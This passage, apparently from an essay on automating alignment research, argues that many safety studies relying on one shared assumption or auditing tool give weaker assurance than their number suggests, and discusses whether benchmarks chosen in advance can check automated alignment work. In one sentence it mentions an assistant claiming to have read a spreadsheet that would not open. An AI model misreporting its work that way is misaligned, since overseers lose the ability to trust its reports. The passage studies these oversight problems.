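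They also argue that a large amount of evidence can be misleading when it shares a weakness. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 per cent. Agents that run on the same model and studies that use the same auditing tool are especially likely to share such assumptions.

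In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't always rely on this, because researchers might discover the mistake only after a dangerous model is in use.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a method works. This answers part of the objection well. People can check whether an assistant still claims to have read a spreadsheet that would not open, and if a faulty correction gets through, the developer can usually find and fix it later. But people still have to judge whether the benchmarks cover the right failures and whether a model that passes them is safe enough to release, and they have many more results to judge when agents run the rest of the loop.
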